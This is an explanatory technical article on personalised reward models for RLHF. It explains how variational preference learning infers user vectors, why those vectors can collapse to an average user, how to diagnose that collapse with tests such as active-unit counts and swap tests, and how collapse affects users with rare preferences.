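# Why learned user representations in preference models collapse to an average user, and how to detect and prevent it

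## What does it mean for a model of many users to collapse to an average user?

A reward model is a program that scores an answer to a prompt. Companies that build AI chatbots train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. Because people want different things from a chatbot, researchers have also built reward models that take a vector representing the user as an additional input, so the same answer can get different scores for two users with opposed tastes.

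During training, these vectors can stop carrying information about the user, or the part of the model that computes the scores can stop using them. In either case, the model has collapsed to an average user, meaning that it gives everyone the same scores, and those scores fit a blend of all the users in the training data.

### Learning one reward from many people

Reward models learn from comparisons. A comparison consists of one prompt and two answers, of which a user has chosen one and rejected the other. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a language model reads the prompt and an answer, and a small extra layer turns its final internal state into a single number, the reward r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to choices. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability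 that A wins against B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

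The formula does not include the person who made the choice. Suppose that 100 users compare a concise answer with a detailed one, and 60 choose the concise answer and 40 the detailed one. Let d be the reward of the concise answer minus the reward of the detailed one. The average loss on this pair is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that picks the answer with the higher reward will pick the concise one for all 100 users, and will be wrong for the same 40 users every time. Collecting more comparisons from the same population does not help, because the split stays at 60/40.

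At 50/50 the best difference is zero, so the reward model learns nothing about the pair, even though all 100 users may have firm opinions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) uses the same contrast between concise and detailed answers to show how a single reward averages over opposed groups. The average need not describe any real user. In the 50/50 case it describes someone who does not care about length, and the 100 users may include nobody like that.

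Part of the problem is that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish users who disagree with each other from users who are each undecided. If each of the 100 users were undecided and chose the concise answer six times out of ten, the data would look the same, and a difference of 0.41 would be a fair description of every user. The Bradley-Terry model handles this kind of noise well, but it also treats disagreement between people as noise.

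Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore steers the assistant away from the subject. The majority gains a little, while low-income students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. The paper calls the user's identity "hidden context" because it influences the choice but is not given to the reward model. It proves that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a single reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it wins against the alternatives.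 An answer that a few users badly need can therefore rank below one that many users slightly prefer.

### Registering disagreement without saying whose it is

The same three researchers proposed distributional preference learning, an early attempt to address this. It gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and the probability that A wins depends on the gap between the two means divided by their combined spread. A 60/40 split fixes only that ratio, at about 0.25. A small gap between narrow distributions fits the split as well as a large gap between wide ones, so the model has to learn the spread from how each answer fares in many other comparisons.

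The method can detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained it on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without labels for which criterion they had used. They measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the answer itself accounts for. A low value suggests hidden context. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. The method can also make a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving them, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its distribution.

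For the 100 users above, such a model could capture that opinion on the two answers is divided, but its output would be the same for every user because it has no information about who prefers which answer. This limits how well it can predict each user's choices. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested the method on simulated users of four types. The method predicted their choices with 57.04% accuracy, compared with 57.07% for an ordinary reward model.

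### User representations, and what it means for them to collapse

The next step was to tell the reward model whom it is serving. The reward becomes r(A, z), where z is a user representation, and the Bradley-Terry formula otherwise stays as it was:

P(A over B, for this user) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

In many designs, an encoder computes z from the user's past comparisons, and a decoder computes the reward from the answer and z. The best-known example is Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL). Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over z rather than a single point.

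In the 60/40 example, if z identifies which of the two groups a user belongs to, the decoder can set the difference at +3 for one group and −3 for the other. It then gives each user's actual choice a probability of 95%, and the average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.05. Kim and Kim found a similar gain when they ran VPL on a small artificial dataset about pets, with one prompt and two types of user who disagree about dogs and cats. Using a language model with 3 billion parameters, VPL predicted 99.67% of choices correctly, compared with 57.48% for a single reward.

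On harder data, they found that VPL could fall back to the behaviour of a single reward model. They call this posterior collapse, a term from earlier work on variational models, meaning that the encoder's output no longer depends on its input. Collapse to the average user is a broader term for any model whose scores no longer depend on the user, even though the users differ. Once r(A, z) is the same for every z that occurs in practice, the decoder is again fitting the pooled data, and its best fit to the 60/40 pair is a score difference of 0.41.

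The word "collapse" is also used more loosely. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that a single shared reward model "inevitably collapses toward the average user". That is true, but such a model cannot do anything else. The puzzle with user representations is that they allow a model to distinguish between users, yet it does not learn to use them.

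### Three cases that look alike from outside

Outside evaluators usually judge a personalised reward model by its accuracy. If it is no more accurate than a plain reward model, it may have collapsed, but other causes can produce the same result and require different fixes.

In this form of collapse, **the encoder gives every user the same vector**, so even a perfect decoder couldn't tell users apart. Kim and Kim found this with VPL on their four-type data, in which the simulated users cared about helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. No dimension of the user representation varied noticeably from user to user, at any setting they tried or with either of their language models. In the main comparison, VPL with the smaller model had an accuracy of 57.03%, about the same as the single reward's 57.07%.

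**The vectors differ, but the decoder seems to ignore the differences.** When Kim and Kim reduced the data to two types of user, helpfulness and honesty, about 88% of the dimensions of the user vectors now varied between users with the smaller language model. Yet accuracy hardly changed, with VPL reaching 62.37% and the single reward 62.25%.

There are other possible explanations for the figures, though. The encoder works from whole prompts and answers, so its vectors may vary with the subjects a user happened to see rather than with the user's tastes, and ignoring that variation would be correct. The helpful answers and the honest answers may also be mostly the same, which would leave little to gain from distinguishing users. Kim and Kim's remedy, which keeps the vectors distinct, reached only 63.28% on these data.

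*PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a model can hold information about a user and fail to use it. It studies assistants that answer questions about images for particular users, and describes a "group preference collapse" in which answers drift towards whatever most users like. This can happen because training erases rare preferences from the user representation, or because the assistant fails to apply a preference that it does have. In one test, the researchers wrote each user's preferences into the prompt, so that an encoder could not lose them, and asked whether the user would like items outside those preferences. A 7-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned on the task still wrongly accepted an item more popular than the user's real choice in 34% of these questions, compared with 62% without fine-tuning. A general tendency to answer yes would also raise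 these rates. The assistants also write answers rather than score them, so the mechanism could carry over to reward models but the numbers do not.

**The users hardly differ on the data.** In this case the average user is the right answer, and nothing has collapsed. How much a model can gain from knowing the user depends on the share of disputed pairs, meaning pairs on which users choose differently. If two equally large groups disagree on one pair in ten, a single reward that gets everything else right is correct 95% of the time, and perfect knowledge of the user can add only five percentage points. If they disagree on one pair in a hundred, it can add only half a point, which would be hard to see in most experiments.

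Real data may be closer to this than researchers had hoped. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that splits each user's reward into a part common to the whole population and a personal part. They fitted it to 200 users of Community Alignment, a large collection of human comparisons, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. When they set every personal part to zero, accuracy barely changed (by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019). The same method did find large personal differences among artificial users with strongly opposed tastes. In one run, a single shared reward predicted 52% of these users' choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues do not rule out that the real users had weaker tastes, or tastes that take a form their model cannot express.

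Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that the published evidence is mixed, with some studies reporting gains from personalised models and others finding that a plain model does as well or better. He studies the question theoretically, for reward models that combine shared features with a set of weights for each user. He proved that the total loss from a simple learner's wrong recommendations stays bounded if the users' weights, taken together, cover every direction of reward that can change which answer is best. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing, at least logarithmically, for every learner in a broad class. His condition therefore concerns only variation in reward that can change which answer is best. For example, if two users both prefer the concise answer, one mildly and one strongly, their rewards differ, but on that pair the same answer is best for both.

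A developer who mistakes agreement among users for a broken encoder can spend a lot of effort pushing the user vectors apart without improving predictions. The opposite mistake is to conclude from flat accuracy that all users want the same thing, and this harms users with rare tastes.

### What it means for users with minority tastes

A collapsed model gives the 40 users who prefer detailed answers the majority's scores, even though they supplied comparisons so that the model could learn their tastes and the provider told them that the scores were personal. With an ordinary reward model, they would at least know that they were using a general product. The provider may also be unaware of the collapse, because the overall accuracy looks normal.

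Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how well personalised reward models predict the choices of users with rare preferences. In one dataset, DSP, each simulated user had one of five sets of preferences. Two were common, with 60% and 25% of the users, and three were rare, with 5% each. VPL correctly predicted 77.18% of the choices of users with common preferences, but only 30.91% for users with rare ones. An ordinary reward model scored 78.76% and 31.47%. Both models did much worse on the rare groups than the 50% expected from random guessing, because they kept predicting the majority's choice. This failure is not visible in VPL's overall accuracy of 70.24%.

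Zhao and colleagues blame the imbalance in the training data, where common preferences supply most of the signal. Because they report only accuracies, not the state of the user vectors, their figures are consistent with a collapse but don't prove one. Personalised models can avoid this result. In the same test, a model that learns a separate vector for each known user predicted 69.67% of the choices of users with rare preferences and 78.40% of everyone else's.

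## How does a preference model infer a user from a few comparisons?

VPL (Poddar et al.) uses an encoder to compute a user's vector from a handful of their comparisons. A new user only has to make a few choices, and the developer does not have to retrain the model. The simplest alternative is to store a vector for each user in the training data, but users who arrive later would not have one. The only information VPL needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which comparisons came from the same user. It does not need the user's age, country or other personal details.

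### From past choices to a score

VPL starts with an ordinary language model, which reads a prompt together with one of its answers. The model's internal state at the end of the text serves as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the text. Poddar and colleagues compute these embeddings once, before training, and keep them frozen. Using embeddings instead of the full text keeps the input short, since a history of eight comparisons contains sixteen answers.

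For each comparison in the history, a small neural network called the pair encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers into one vector. An attention layer then merges the vectors from all the comparisons by taking a weighted average. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so more informative comparisons can count for more. The output is a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each dimension of the user representation. The representation had 512 dimensions in the experiments with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 1,024 in those with Meta's Llama-2-7B.

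Together, μ and s define a bell-shaped distribution over the vectors that could stand for this user. VPL draws one vector from it:

z = μ + s · ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A large s means the history leaves the user's tastes uncertain, for instance because it contains only pairs on which everyone agrees. To score a new answer, the decoder joins z to the answer's embedding and passes the result through another small network, which outputs the reward r(A, z).

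On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that the encoder learned well only if they showed it each training comparison several times, each time with a different sample of the user's other choices as the history. They used four or eight copies of each comparison.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of a user's choice averaged over every z the user might have:

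ln ∫ P(A over B | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before the model has any comparisons from the user. The integral runs over hundreds of dimensions and is too expensive to compute. VPL therefore uses a standard substitute, the evidence lower bound. For a user with history H who then chooses A over B, training maximises

E[ ln σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) ] − β · KL( q(z | H) ‖ p(z) ).

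The encoder outputs the distribution q(z | H), and E means the average over vectors z drawn from it. The first term is the Bradley-Terry fit from the previous section, with z as an extra input to the decoder. It is high when the decoder gives the user's actual choice a high probability.

The second term, the KL term, measures how far the encoder has moved this user's distribution from the prior, and is zero when the two are identical. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, each dimension contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual histories. It also keeps all users in the same region of the vector space. Poddar and colleagues need this because they later train robots on vectors drawn from the prior, and those vectors must resemble the vectors of real users. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. At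 β = 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the ideal quantity. With a smaller β, that guarantee no longer holds, and prediction gets more weight relative to the penalty.

Poddar and colleagues give an example from their Pets data that shows how the terms interact. In two earlier comparisons, a user preferred a sentence about cats and their litter to one about dogs exploring their surroundings, and a sentence about cats' scratching habits to one about dogs' personalities. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that z has a single dimension, with cat lovers on the positive side, and that the encoder turns this history into μ = 2 and s = 0.5. A draw might then give z = 1.7. If the decoder gives any cat sentence a reward 2z higher than any dog sentence, the difference here is 3.4. The model then assigns a 97% probability to this user choosing cats over dogs again, and the loss on that comparison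 is 0.03. Without any information about the user, the loss would be 0.69.

The KL term for this user is 2.32. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for Pets, so the penalty is about 0.0002, far less than the 0.66 by which the user representation reduces the loss on this comparison. At β = 1, the penalty would exceed that reduction, and training would push the encoder's output back towards the prior.

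In the printed example, however, the model has to predict a choice between cats and birds. Every user in Pets would choose the birds, so the model can predict this correctly without z.

Poddar and colleagues list β = 0 for their other language dataset, UltraFeedback-P. That removes the KL term, so the encoder could move users any distance from the prior without being penalized. VPL's results on that dataset therefore provide little evidence about how the method behaves with the KL penalty. Kim and Kim, who later reported the collapse, used small positive values.

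### Putting users on the same scale

Comparisons do not determine how far apart a user's rewards should be. If a user always prefers concise answers, a reward difference of 3 gives each of those choices a probability of 95%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Any further increase improves the fit slightly, so no finite difference fits best. The model can therefore learn a reward difference ten times larger for one user than for another whose tastes are equally strong.

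This causes problems when a developer trains one robot or chatbot on the rewards of many users, because the users with the largest reward values dominate the training. It also makes it hard to find situations where users disagree, since their rewards are not comparable. It does not affect predictions of a single user's choices.

Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with a win rate:

r′(A, z) = the average of P(A over B | z) over a sample of alternatives B.

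Suppose three answers have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for one user and 30, 0 and −30 for another. Their win rates against the other two answers are about 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 for the first user and 1, 0.50 and 0 for the second, so the tenfold difference in rewards almost disappears. The order of the answers stays the same for each user, so the rescaling doesn't affect accuracy in predicting choices. The win rate is a Borda count within one user's preferences, and it has a similar weakness to the Borda count across users because it hardly distinguishes a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

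In a simulated maze, where a robot had to reach the user's preferred goal, win rates led to more successes than raw rewards or two simpler corrections. Of those corrections, dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well, but dividing by each user's average reward failed badly. Poddar and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the rescaled rewards. Their language experiments measured only how well the reward model predicts choices.

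### Two artificial datasets

No large collection of comparisons from users with clearly different tastes existed in 2024, so Poddar and colleagues made their own. For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Every comparison has the same prompt, a request to talk about one kind of pet, and two sentences about different animals. Both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats. They therefore disagree on only one of the six possible pairings, or about 17% of comparisons if all pairings are equally common. A second version keeps only the comparisons between dogs and cats. In both versions, the user's history consists of one to four dog-cat comparisons, and each one directly reveals the user's type.

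UltraFeedback-P is harder because its prompts and answers cover many subjects. It is built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers separately on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues invented users who each care about one of these qualities and always choose the answer that scores higher on it. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has a type for each of the four qualities.

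The results depend heavily on which pairs are used. For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed or the scores were tied, leaving about 4,000 disputed pairs per type. They describe the original dataset as having 64,000 pairs, so if they filtered all of it, the two types clearly disagreed on only about 6%. For UF-P-4, they removed the pairs on which all four types agreed and then, for each type, the pairs that type scored as ties, leaving about 7,500 pairs per type. Any two types can still agree on many of these pairs, and those pairs don't help tell the two types apart.

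User histories in UltraFeedback-P come from a small fixed pool of comparisons, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a survey that each new user fills in. Each history is a random sample from the pool, with eight comparisons in UF-P-2 and two to eight in UF-P-4. This makes the encoder's task easier than it would be in a real product. Because the same few questions recur throughout training, an encoder could learn what each answer implies about the user's type without learning to interpret unfamiliar comparisons. In UF-P-2, a single remembered question is enough to identify the type. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed survey as a limitation and suggest that future work infer preferences from ordinary conversation.

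### What VPL achieved in 2024

The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Data (language model) | Single reward | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.92% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UF-P-2 (Llama-2-7B) | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |
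| UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |

Poddar and colleagues report overall gains of 10 to 25% over earlier methods. The individual gains over a single reward model range more widely, from 5 percentage points on the full Pets data to 37 on its disputed pairs. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, while the Llama-2 figures come from one run.

On the full Pets data, a single reward gets 95% of choices right because most pairs have the same winner for everyone. On UF-P-2, the two user types give opposite answers on every pair, so if the types are equally common, no single reward can get more than 50% right.

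Poddar and colleagues also plotted the user representations from UltraFeedback-P with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together when it reduces many dimensions to two. The representations clustered by user type. A plot like this shows that the encoder distinguishes users, but it doesn't show whether the decoder uses the difference.

A test with corrupted histories gives better evidence on that point. Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the choices in the users' histories after training and measured accuracy again. VPL still beat the earlier methods with 25% reversed, and longer histories made it more robust. With 50% reversed, a history contains no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of a single reward. Its advantage therefore came from the histories, and the model in this test had not collapsed.

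One experiment allows a rough estimate of how close VPL came to the best possible accuracy. Poddar and colleagues trained a single reward model and VPL on the honesty type alone, using the UF-P-4 data. With only one type, there was nothing to infer about the user, and the single reward model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. The remaining errors must come from the difficulty of predicting GPT-4's scores. If about 77% is also a realistic ceiling for the other types, VPL nearly reached it on UF-P-2 but covered only about a third of the distance on UF-P-4, from 53% to 61%. The ceiling may well be different for the other types.

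VPL also worked in simulations of household robots. In one, 100 users each ranked five places in a house where the robot could put a bowl, and VPL predicted their preferences much better than earlier methods did. In a tidying task, accuracy rose with the number of comparisons, because some involved objects that all users would put in the same place and so didn't help distinguish between users. Choosing the comparisons carefully halved the number the robot needed.

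### Why the results proved fragile

All the evidence from 2024 comes from simulated users. In the language experiments, these users belong to two or four types, and users of the same type have identical tastes. The encoder therefore needs at most two bits of information to identify a user's type. These experiments do not test whether VPL can represent the more gradual differences between real people.

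Later work found that the gains could disappear even with simulated users. Kim and Kim trained VPL on their own versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 and found it no more accurate than a single reward. Their UF-P-2 was much larger, with 55,636 training examples, and it must have included many pairs on which the two types agree, because their single reward predicted 62% of choices. That would be impossible if the types were equally common and disagreed on every pair. Pairs on which the types agree make the user representation less useful in training, and if they also appear in the histories, they give the encoder less information about the user's type. Kim and Kim also used newer Llama 3 models, so they didn't repeat the original experiment exactly, and both sets of results can be right.

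The change of data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because VPL also became less reliable on Pets. In Kim and Kim's tests, it predicted nearly every choice correctly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but its accuracy was 75.33% with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two types of user in Pets disagree about cats and dogs, so they should be among the easiest to tell apart.

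## How can one test whether a model tells its users apart?

Overall accuracy cannot show whether a reward model has collapsed, so researchers examine the vectors that the encoder produces or measure how predictions change when the decoder receives a different vector.

A test needs to cover both the encoder and the decoder, because they can fail separately. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two partial forms of posterior collapse. In inference collapse, the encoder's output equals the prior for every input. In model collapse, the decoder no longer depends on the latent variable z, so even a perfect encoder would return the prior. Either form can appear partway through training without the other.

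### Plotting the user vectors

Kim and Kim used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to plot the 1,024-dimensional user representations from their VPL experiments in two dimensions, and coloured each point by the user's type. On Pets, the two user types formed separate groups. On both the two-type and four-type versions of UltraFeedback-P, all users formed a single cluster with the types mixed together.

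A plot is a quick first check, but it gives no number to compare between models, and its appearance depends on the method's settings. Colouring the points also requires known user types, which aren't available for real people. Vectors can also spread out without improving predictions much. When Kim and Kim gave VPL a more flexible distribution over user vectors, the vectors for the four-type data no longer formed one cluster, but accuracy with the larger language model only rose from 57.14% to 58.65%.

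### Counting active units

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced a way to count the dimensions that a variational model uses. For each dimension u, one records the mean μ_u that the encoder outputs for every history in the test set, and then computes the variance of those means:

A_u = Var(μ_u) across histories.

A dimension is active if A_u, the variance of its mean across users, exceeds a small threshold. Burda and colleagues used 0.01. Kim and Kim used 0.005 and reported the share of the 1,024 dimensions that were active. If the encoder gives every user the same vector, all the variances are zero and no dimension is active. If a dimension's mean is +0.1 for half of the users and −0.1 for the other half, its variance is 0.01, so it is active under Kim and Kim's threshold. If the means are +0.05 and −0.05, the variance is 0.0025 and the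 dimension is inactive.

The threshold is arbitrary, but its exact value rarely matters. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared it with an entropy-based criterion in 180 trained autoencoders, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions. The variances of active and inactive dimensions were so far apart that a wide range of thresholds would have sorted them the same way. The paper did not study reward models, where the separation could be less clear.

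The table shows what Kim and Kim measured for VPL at three values of β, the weight of the KL term. Each number is an average over three training runs.

| Language model | β | Active units, two types | Accuracy, two types | Active units, four types | Accuracy, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0% | 62.04% | 0% | 56.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 88% | 62.37% | 0% | 57.03% |
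| Llama-3.2-3B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 14% | 62.29% | 0% | 57.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | single reward | – | 62.25% | – | 57.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0% | 62.46% | 0% | 57.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 91% | 62.66% | 0% | 57.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 91% | 62.54% | 0% | 57.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | single reward | – | 62.59% | – | 57.40% |

On the four-type data, VPL had no active units in any of the 18 training runs, and its accuracy stayed at about 57%, the same as a single reward model, so the encoder and the predictions both point to collapse. Kim and Kim state in their conference slides that VPL collapses at every β they tested. By their own measure, this is true only on the four-type data, because some units were active in four of the six settings on the two-type data.

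Those active units did not improve the predictions, however. With the 8-billion-parameter model and β = 3×10⁻⁶, 91% of the dimensions were active, yet VPL's accuracy was 62.66%, compared with 62.59% for a single reward. Lowering β to 3×10⁻⁷ removed every active unit and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, about as much as accuracy varied between training runs. When Kim and Kim shortened the histories in the four-type data to between two and four comparisons, about 31% of the dimensions became active, but accuracy was 56.92%, compared with 56.94% for a single reward.

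One possible explanation is that the active units track the topics of the comparisons rather than the user's taste. In Kim and Kim's UltraFeedback-P data, a history contains up to eight comparisons from a pool of 16, so two users of the same type have usually answered different sets of questions. Suppose a dimension's mean is +1 when the history includes a particular coding question and −1 when it doesn't, and half of the histories include it. The variance is then 1, which is 200 times the threshold, although the dimension contains no information about what the user likes.

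With simulated users, a researcher can check for this by splitting the variance into two parts:

Var(μ_u) = variance between the averages of the user types + average variance within a type.

Only the variance between user types can help the decoder tell them apart. Kim and Kim report the total variance, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of it came from differences in taste.

Counting active units can also miss information, because a dimension that varies very little may still carry some. Clapham and colleagues could often recover properties of the input, including its class label, from dimensions that counted as collapsed. This was most common in a type of model whose prior depends on the label.

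In a reward model, small differences could add up across dimensions. Suppose two types of user differ only in having means of +0.05 and −0.05 in each of 1,024 dimensions, and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every dimension. No dimension would be active, but a decoder that combined all of them could identify the type about 95% of the time. VPL's accuracy on the four-type data suggests that this did not happen there. Still, a count of zero active dimensions is not enough to establish collapse without an accuracy figure.

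### Reversing all of a user's choices

One way to separate taste from topic is to keep the questions in the history the same and change only the answers. For each real user, Kim and Kim created a swapped user by exchanging the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. They then ran the encoder on both histories and measured the distance between the two means:

D = √[ (1/d) · Σ (μ_u − μ_u,swap)² ],

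where d is the number of dimensions and the sum runs over all of them. They did the same for the logarithm of the variance. If D is zero, the encoder's mean does not depend on which answers the user chose.

Kim and Kim ran this test on Pets with both language models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the distances for the mean and the log-variance both fell to about zero during training, which they describe as collapse. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the two means moved apart and settled at roughly opposite values (μ_swap ≈ −μ), while the variance hardly changed. One would expect this from a useful encoder, because reversing the choices reverses the inferred taste but doesn't change the amount of evidence in the history.

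The result for the larger model is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. VPL with that model predicted 75.33% of the choices on Pets, compared with 60.74% for a single reward. It could not have achieved that gain if the encoder's output did not depend on the user's choices. The plotted run may differ from the runs used to measure accuracy, or the decoder may have used a difference in the encoder's output that is too small to see on the plot. Either way, this run is weaker evidence of collapse than the results on the four-type data.

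Passing the swap test is also easier than telling real users apart. If two types of user disagree on 20% of pairs, their answers to the same eight questions differ on 1.6 questions on average, whereas swapping changes all eight. An encoder could detect a change that large and still miss the difference between the two types. On UltraFeedback-P, swapping the answers of a user who cares about honesty creates one who always prefers the less honest answer, and the data contain no such user.

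The sign can also reverse without any learning. An encoder might subtract the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one, average the differences and multiply the average by a random matrix. Its output would change sign when the chosen and rejected answers are swapped, even before training. In Kim and Kim's healthy run, the means started close together and separated during training, so that encoder did learn to respond to the choices. The test does not show whether the decoder uses what the encoder has learned.

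### Replacing the user vector with noise

To test the decoder, Kim and Kim compared its predictions with the user's vector z and with a random vector ε from the prior. For each comparison, they computed

ln P(chosen over rejected | z) − ln P(chosen over rejected | ε).

If the decoder gives the user's choice a probability of 97% with the right vector and 50% with a random one, the difference in log-probability is 0.66. If it ignores the vector, the difference is zero. With VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first but soon drifted towards zero, which made its output almost identical to the prior. In a model that had not collapsed, the difference persisted.

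This is direct evidence of inference collapse, but it is weak evidence about the decoder. If the encoder returns the prior for every user, z is itself a random vector, so the test compares one random vector with another. The decoder might still use an informative vector if it received one.

A large difference can also be misleading. With a very small β, the encoder can place its vectors far from the prior with little penalty. Suppose it gives every user the same vector, with a value of 5 in every dimension. The decoder has only received that vector, so random ones may badly disrupt its scores. The test would then show a large difference for a completely collapsed model.

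*VISTA* (2026), which infers users' values from survey answers, calls collapse a known limitation of VPL, citing Kim and Kim rather than measuring it again.

### Using another user's vector

Replacing the user's vector with another user's avoids the problem with random noise, because the decoder has seen similar vectors in training. The own-versus-other-user test measures

gap = accuracy with the user's own vector − accuracy with another user's vector,

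on comparisons that the model did not see in training. If every user has the same vector, or if the decoder ignores the vectors, the gap is zero. Eldagla and colleagues found an average gap of 40 percentage points among artificial users with strongly opposed tastes, and a gap close to zero on two collections of human comparisons.

A positive gap is harder to interpret, because another user's history usually differs in subject as well as in taste. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories. The model also receives a compressed version of six earlier articles from the user's history. The study kept the trained model fixed and changed only the history.

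| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| A history built from other users' articles, matched by category and text | 78.4% |
| The history of a similar user | 75.8% |
| The history of a random user | 69.2% |
| No history, in a separate model trained without any | 77.1% |

The user's own history raised the score by only 2.3 points over a model trained without histories, while replacing it with a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 points. Most of that drop therefore came from the harm done by an irrelevant history. Topic accounted for much of this, since the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points when the researchers supplied only the category labels of the six articles. Hiding the history from the model trained with it lowered the score by 4.8 points, which also overstated the history's value because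 that model had learned to rely on it.

The advantage also depended on whether the user was in the training data. In a separate experiment, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Part of the apparent personalisation may have come from recognising users seen in training.

The topic problem may be smaller in reward models. Sorting articles depends directly on subject, and a user who usually writes about politics is likely to do so again. In a comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so knowing the user's usual subjects helps less in choosing between them. An unfamiliar mix of subjects in the history could still disturb the decoder. If two users have answered the same survey questions, a researcher can avoid this by keeping the questions and substituting only the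 other user's choices. In UltraFeedback-P, users answer different samples from a shared pool of questions, but the users are simulated, so a researcher can work out how another type of user would have answered the same sample.

Even when the topics match, a positive gap does not establish that personalisation is useful. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, tested video recommenders that learn how much each user cares about features such as images, text and sound. They measured two differences:

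identifiability gap = accuracy with the user's own weights − accuracy with another user's weights

utility gap = accuracy with the user's own weights − accuracy with one set of weights for everyone.

Swapping weights between users can make a recommender much worse even when personalised weights don't improve it. In one recommender, the swap lowered performance by 4.64 points, but even with the correct weights the recommender did 0.69 points worse than one that used the same weights for everyone. Zheng and colleagues traced the large drop to computing the weights from a vector that also represented the user's general tastes. When they gave the weights a separate input, swapping them lowered performance by only 0.02 points, and the recommender still did worse than the one with shared weights.

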